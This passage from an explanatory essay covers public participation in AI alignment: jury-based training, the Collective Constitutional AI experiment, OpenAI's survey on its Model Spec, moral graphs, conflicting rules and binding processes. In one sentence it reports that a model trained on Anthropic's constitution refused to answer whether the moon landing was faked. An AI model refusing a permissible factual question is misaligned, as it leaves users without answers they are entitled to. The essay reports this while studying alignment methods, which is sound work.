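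A fuller description of each person should reduce such errors. Leike prefers participants' own accounts to demographic labels, because people of the same age, sex and background often disagree. He also suggests asking participants how well the model represents them, and comparing simulated decisions with those of real mini-publics. The second check is better, because a person may recognise her own phrasing and overlook a vote she would not have cast. It is also more expensive, so the company should use it most on subjects where the simulation has little data or where a mistake would hurt a particular group.

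Even an accurate prediction of a group's decision would leave a problem of consent. Someone who argued her case and lost may accept the result because she had a say, but she has less reason to accept it if a model predicted that she would have lost. This matters little for the length of a chatbot's answers but a great deal for whether it helps people put pressure on the dying. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues more broadly that even real deliberation by randomly chosen citizens is a limited model of democracy. A campaign by disabled people against the chatbot's policy would also be democratic, and a company that had consulted a group of randomly chosen citizens would still need to listen to the campaign.

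### What researchers have tried

The strongest evidence comes from systems that write statements for small groups. Bakker et al. and Tessler et al. trained models on the judgements of thousands of people, then tested them on people who had taken part in the discussions. They showed that a model can predict individual agreement well enough to draft statements that most members of a group accept. Neither study trained a general chatbot to follow a group's decisions in conversations with other users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation.

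Researchers have also built several training methods on the idea behind Nash learning. These methods change how training combines comparisons, but they don't by themselves change who makes the comparisons or let those people talk with each other before they make them.

As of October 2026, no company appears to have published a training run in which juries ranked a general chatbot's answers and an explicit voting rule combined the rankings. Conitzer and colleagues wrote a position paper without experiments, and Leike's full system also remains a proposal. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They called for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology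 industry. Bachmann and colleagues write that a small number of people still typically make the important choices in AI development.

A company or university could test jury training on a small open model. It could collect three kinds of data on 1,000 contested prompts, spending the same amount on each: separate comparisons from individuals, rankings by juries, and decisions by groups that had discussed the prompts. It would train one copy of the model on each kind and give all three copies new prompts. Fresh groups would then discuss which copy's answers the chatbot should give to everyone. Some members should be seriously ill or disabled, since they are the people most likely to be in the father's position in requests like the daughter's.

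## Training on rules that a group has agreed

A group that has discussed the daughter's email may agree that nobody should use a chatbot to pressure a sick person. A company can train on that rule instead of on the group's ranking of three drafts. It gives the rule to an AI grader, a language model that compares two answers and picks the one that fits the rule better. The company then trains the reward model on the grader's choices rather than on human comparisons. Once people have agreed on the rule, the grader can apply it to as many answers as the company needs.

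This method comes from Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic wrote the original list of rules, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, let members of the public write one.

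### From a public statement to a reward

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month, because pilot tests without this filter had attracted spam. They thought the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT haven't recently discussed it with friends or family, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI.

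Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

Three of the statements concerned disability. They asked for an AI that was accessible to people with disabilities, one that was also adaptable and flexible, and one that was understanding of them. To become part of the constitution, a statement needed broad support. Polis divided the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other, and the researchers calculated each statement's group-aware consensus:

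GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

The cut-off was 0.723, or about 85% agreement in each group if both agreed equally. For example, a statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and be included. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller would score 0.59 and be left out, even though its overall support would be almost the same. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is broadly right, although a large dissenting group could still keep a rule out. Disabled people could not have done so as a group, because the researchers didn't calculate a separate score for them.

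Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Some borderline statements must have passed or failed by chance. If people had spread their votes evenly, fewer than 50 members of the smaller group would have voted on each statement, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A consensus filter also leaves out most contested questions. One of the starting statements put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The filter removes such statements if people are divided over them, so the grader gets no guidance on which value should prevail.

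The researchers merged the three disability statements into one instruction, which required the grader to choose the answer that was "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

An invented example shows how this rule becomes a reward. A blind man asks how to filter a spreadsheet column and mentions that he uses a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. One answer tells him to click the small funnel beside the green heading. The other gives him keyboard commands. The grader reads the prompt, the rule and both answers, and gives a 90% probability that the second answer fits the rule better. The reward model trains on this pair with binary cross-entropy, the loss used for thumbs ratings, but the target is the grader's 90% instead of a click. The loss is lowest when the Bradley–Terry formula also gives the second answer a 90% chance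 of winning, which happens when the reward model scores it 2.2 points higher than the first. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like the second one more likely, even for prompts that no participant saw.

In the real experiment, the disability rule probably had much less influence. Constitutional AI normally applies one randomly chosen rule to each pair of answers. With dozens of rules, the disability rule would have applied to at most a few pairs in a hundred. The answers were responses to harmful prompts, where accessibility rarely matters. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts for both constitutions and suggest that prompts tailored to the public's rules might have worked better. Both models also learned to be helpful from ordinary human feedback, so the rules replaced only some of the human comparisons.

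### How the public's model compared

Huang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more of its rules described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

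| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Types of social bias on which it was less biased | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

An Elo score is a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. A 22-point lead means raters would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. That difference is barely significant. The paper's table also labels the measure "harmfulness", which would make a higher score worse rather than better. Overall, the public's rules did little or no damage to the model's abilities.

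The bias test asks questions that don't contain enough information to answer and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. Disability showed one of the larger improvements, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain it. The evidence for this is weak because the test measures stereotypes about disabled people, while the disability rule concerns whether answers suit them. Other rules, such as the one on fairness and impartiality, could also have had the same effect. Training a third copy of the model without the disability rule would show how much that rule contributed.

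On political questions, the public's model gave answers that matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People with strong opinions can still want a chatbot to be impartial, so training a model on the public's rules can make its answers less like the public's own.

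The public's model was more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but the researchers chose prompts that were likely to reveal differences, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

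### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI began its work on public input in 2023 with grants for experiments in democratic processes. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* presents these experiments as a way to govern AI behaviour. They didn't bind OpenAI to adopt anything. Two years later, the company asked members of the public about behaviour covered by the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

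OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, with a third of the participants in the United States. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each one ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts for which the best answer was debatable, and explained each ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could give their explanations in their own language.

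OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking read the Model Spec and rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't necessarily mean that people agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants fairly often without reading the document. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would show how much difference the document made.

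OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' views and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The automated approach missed that people wanted the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher could infer this. OpenAI didn't ask participants to approve the final proposals.

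One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the work, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text kept that limit but made clear that content for a broad audience was allowed whatever the topic, politician or party. In its model release notes, OpenAI credits the survey with several improvements to the Model Spec in September 2025.

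OpenAI turned down two other proposals for now. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also forbid individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them first. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and safeguards. Less than two months later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*.

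OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the political proposal. Someone who ranks four answers can tell whether a tailored message appeals to them, but they can't see what millions of such messages would do to an election. Asking people for rules doesn't solve this problem if the company infers the rules from people's reactions to single answers.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) listed this work among the forms of public feedback the company was investing in. However, OpenAI's notes on the updates of October and December 2025 and August 2026 don't attribute any changes to a public-input exercise.

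### Interviews instead of votes

A vote on a statement doesn't show why someone agrees with it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose collecting people's reasons in a "moral graph". A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult prompt, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they would pay attention to if they were helping the girl. It then summarises the value behind their reply on a short card.

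For the daughter's request, one card might describe helping people say difficult things plainly, and another might describe noticing whether a sick person feels free to refuse. Other participants read about someone who moves from the first value to the second and judge whether that person has become wiser. If most of them think so, the graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second. A company could then train its chatbot on the values that people most often judged wiser in that kind of situation.

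In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. About as many thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value highest. On the abortion prompt, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although those women had no extra votes. This could help when a minority has much more experience of a problem, or much more at stake.

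The language model that conducts the interviews and writes the cards may make some values sound wiser than others. People may also disagree about what counts as wiser. A devout participant might see a move away from her church's teaching as a loss, however thoughtfully the card describes it. The trial tested whether people accepted the graph, not how well a chatbot trained on it would behave.

### What rules do better than ratings

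The main advantage of a rule is that it can be used in many cases. A rule against pressuring sick people covers answers about care homes as well as assisted dying, and an AI grader can apply it to 100,000 pairs of answers without anyone recruiting more jurors.

Published rules also let people object without having seen a conversation. The father can't rate his daughter's email, but he or a disability group can read a rule that allows such emails and argue against it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than annotators' individual choices. Published rules also give a company a standard to check behaviour against, which a thumbs-down does not. OpenAI says a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended.

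But people can agree on a rule without agreeing on what it means. Almost everyone may support respect for human autonomy, but on the daughter's request, some would say this means helping her write what she wants, and others would say it means protecting her father's freedom to decide. One rule in the public constitution asks for the answer with "the most good qualities", which gives the grader almost no guidance on what counts as good. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle can disagree about how to apply it, so some of the agreement they found may have been only about wording.

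*C3AI* describes earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made models fairly harmless, but specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. Specific rules cover fewer cases, though, so a company needs more of them. It can also attach examples to the rules, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec. If a group agrees on a rule and then decides 50 sample cases, the company can check whether the grader reaches the same decisions. Juries that rank single answers would be useful for this check.

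A grader isn't necessarily more consistent than people. It may favor whichever answer comes first, or decide differently if someone rewords the rule. The company can test for this by swapping the order of the answers and trying several wordings. The company still has to compare the grader's decisions with people's, because a grader can be consistent and wrong. A careless annotator affects only the answers she judges, but a grader that treats "accessible" as meaning "simple" will make the same mistake across the whole training set.

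### When two rules conflict

The public constitution includes one rule that favours the answer most helpful to the user and another that favours the answer that treats people with the most respect and dignity. Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between such rules to the model, and they acknowledge that these choices need much more human input.

In an invented example, the grader compares the daughter's persuasive email with a gentler one. It picks the persuasive email 80% of the time under the helpfulness rule and 25% under the dignity rule. If training uses the two rules equally often, the grader picks the persuasive email in 52.5% of comparisons. As with the wedding toasts, training can turn that small lead into near certainty that the model will write the persuasive email. If the constitution contains three versions of the dignity rule, the persuasive email's share falls to about 39%,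 and training favors the gentler email instead.

The outcome can therefore depend on how often a constitution repeats an idea. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements partly for this reason, but some repetition remained. At least four rules in the public constitution concern truth or factual accuracy, and only one concerns disability. If the grader draws each rule equally often, truth counts about four times as much as disability. That may be the right balance, but participants never voted on how much each rule should count.

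Under OpenAI's chain of command, each rule or instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Users can't override hard safety limits, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb, but they can ask the chatbot to make fun of them, because the policy against abuse is a default that users can change.

Ranking rules by authority is clearer than drawing them at random, and a critic can see which rule takes priority. It works less well for the daughter's request if both relevant rules have the same authority. For such cases, OpenAI uses examples and lists of considerations, which it compares to court rulings that interpret a constitution. But a court hears both sides and gives its reasons in public, whereas the daughter and her father can't argue their cases before an AI grader that decides millions of comparisons during training.

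### Who keeps the final say

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that even good discussions about rules wouldn't fundamentally change who holds power. The company would still decide what its model is for and where to deploy it. They want companies to hold a lasting dialogue with different groups about those questions, supported by institutions that outlast any one project.

Suppose the thirty nurses agree on excellent rules for how a chatbot should discuss drug doses, and the developer trains on all of them. The hospital then replaces its night pharmacist with the chatbot. Nobody asked the nurses about that decision, though they may care much more about it than about the wording of the answers.

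The public-input projects so far give some support to this argument. Anthropic's participants read that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but the researchers removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to do so. Removing it was sensible for a list of training rules, but whether a chatbot should be able to report crimes is the kind of question about purpose that Cooper and Zafiroglu have in mind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover a company's wider decisions and could distract from them.

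The higher a rule's authority, the less likely OpenAI is to accept a proposal from the public to change it. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, many of which users can already change themselves. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

Developers have serious reasons for keeping the final say, and it would be reckless to weaken a safety limit because of one survey. OpenAI says its reviewers have to consider risks that survey participants can't see, such as mass manipulation, and whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. Participants judged each prompt separately, so someone could support erotica without considering how to keep it from children. A sample of 1,000 people is also small compared with the world's population.

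These are good reasons not to treat an early survey as binding, but they don't show that only the company should decide when to overrule the public. OpenAI itself argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. Technical expertise can't either, so the company's engineers can say whether a rule would work but have no special authority to say whether it is fair. A company also has a financial interest in many of these decisions. If it cites safety when it rejects a rule that would reduce its revenue, outsiders need some way to check whether that was the real reason.

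### What a binding process would require

A binding process would have to begin before anyone writes rules for answers. According to Bachmann and colleagues, the first collective decision is whether to build or use an AI system in a particular setting at all. The nurses, patients and pharmacists would need the option of keeping the night pharmacist. People without technical knowledge might need time with experts, or organisations to represent them.

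The company would also have to commit before it saw the result. It could promise to adopt whatever the group decides unless the rule breaks the law or creates a serious danger, with those exceptions written down in advance. An outside panel would decide whether an exception applied, so that the company could not reject a decision it disliked just by calling it dangerous. Bachmann and colleagues want a deliberative council with expert advisers to set each group's weight, partly to stop developers from using technical arguments to override the public.

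Before the rule takes effect, the group should approve its final wording and see how it changes real answers. These steps would have caught cases where OpenAI misunderstood what participants wanted. Outside inspectors would then need access to the grader, the training data and the finished model to check that the rule had a real effect on training.

People, including those who don't use the chatbot, would also need a way to challenge the result. If a disability group showed that a rule had led to emails pressuring sick parents, the panel could order a correction or send the rule back for another discussion. A contract, company charter or law would have to require all this, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

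Binding decisions have drawbacks too. A group can make a bad decision, and a slow process can delay an urgent correction. A thousand Americans have no obvious right to set rules for users in Kenya, and a company that binds itself may lose customers to one that doesn't. A sensible start would therefore be one question in one country, such as whether a chatbot should help relatives persuade a dying person to consider assisted dying. Before the group decides, the company would promise to train its model on the decision and to let outsiders test whether the model follows it.
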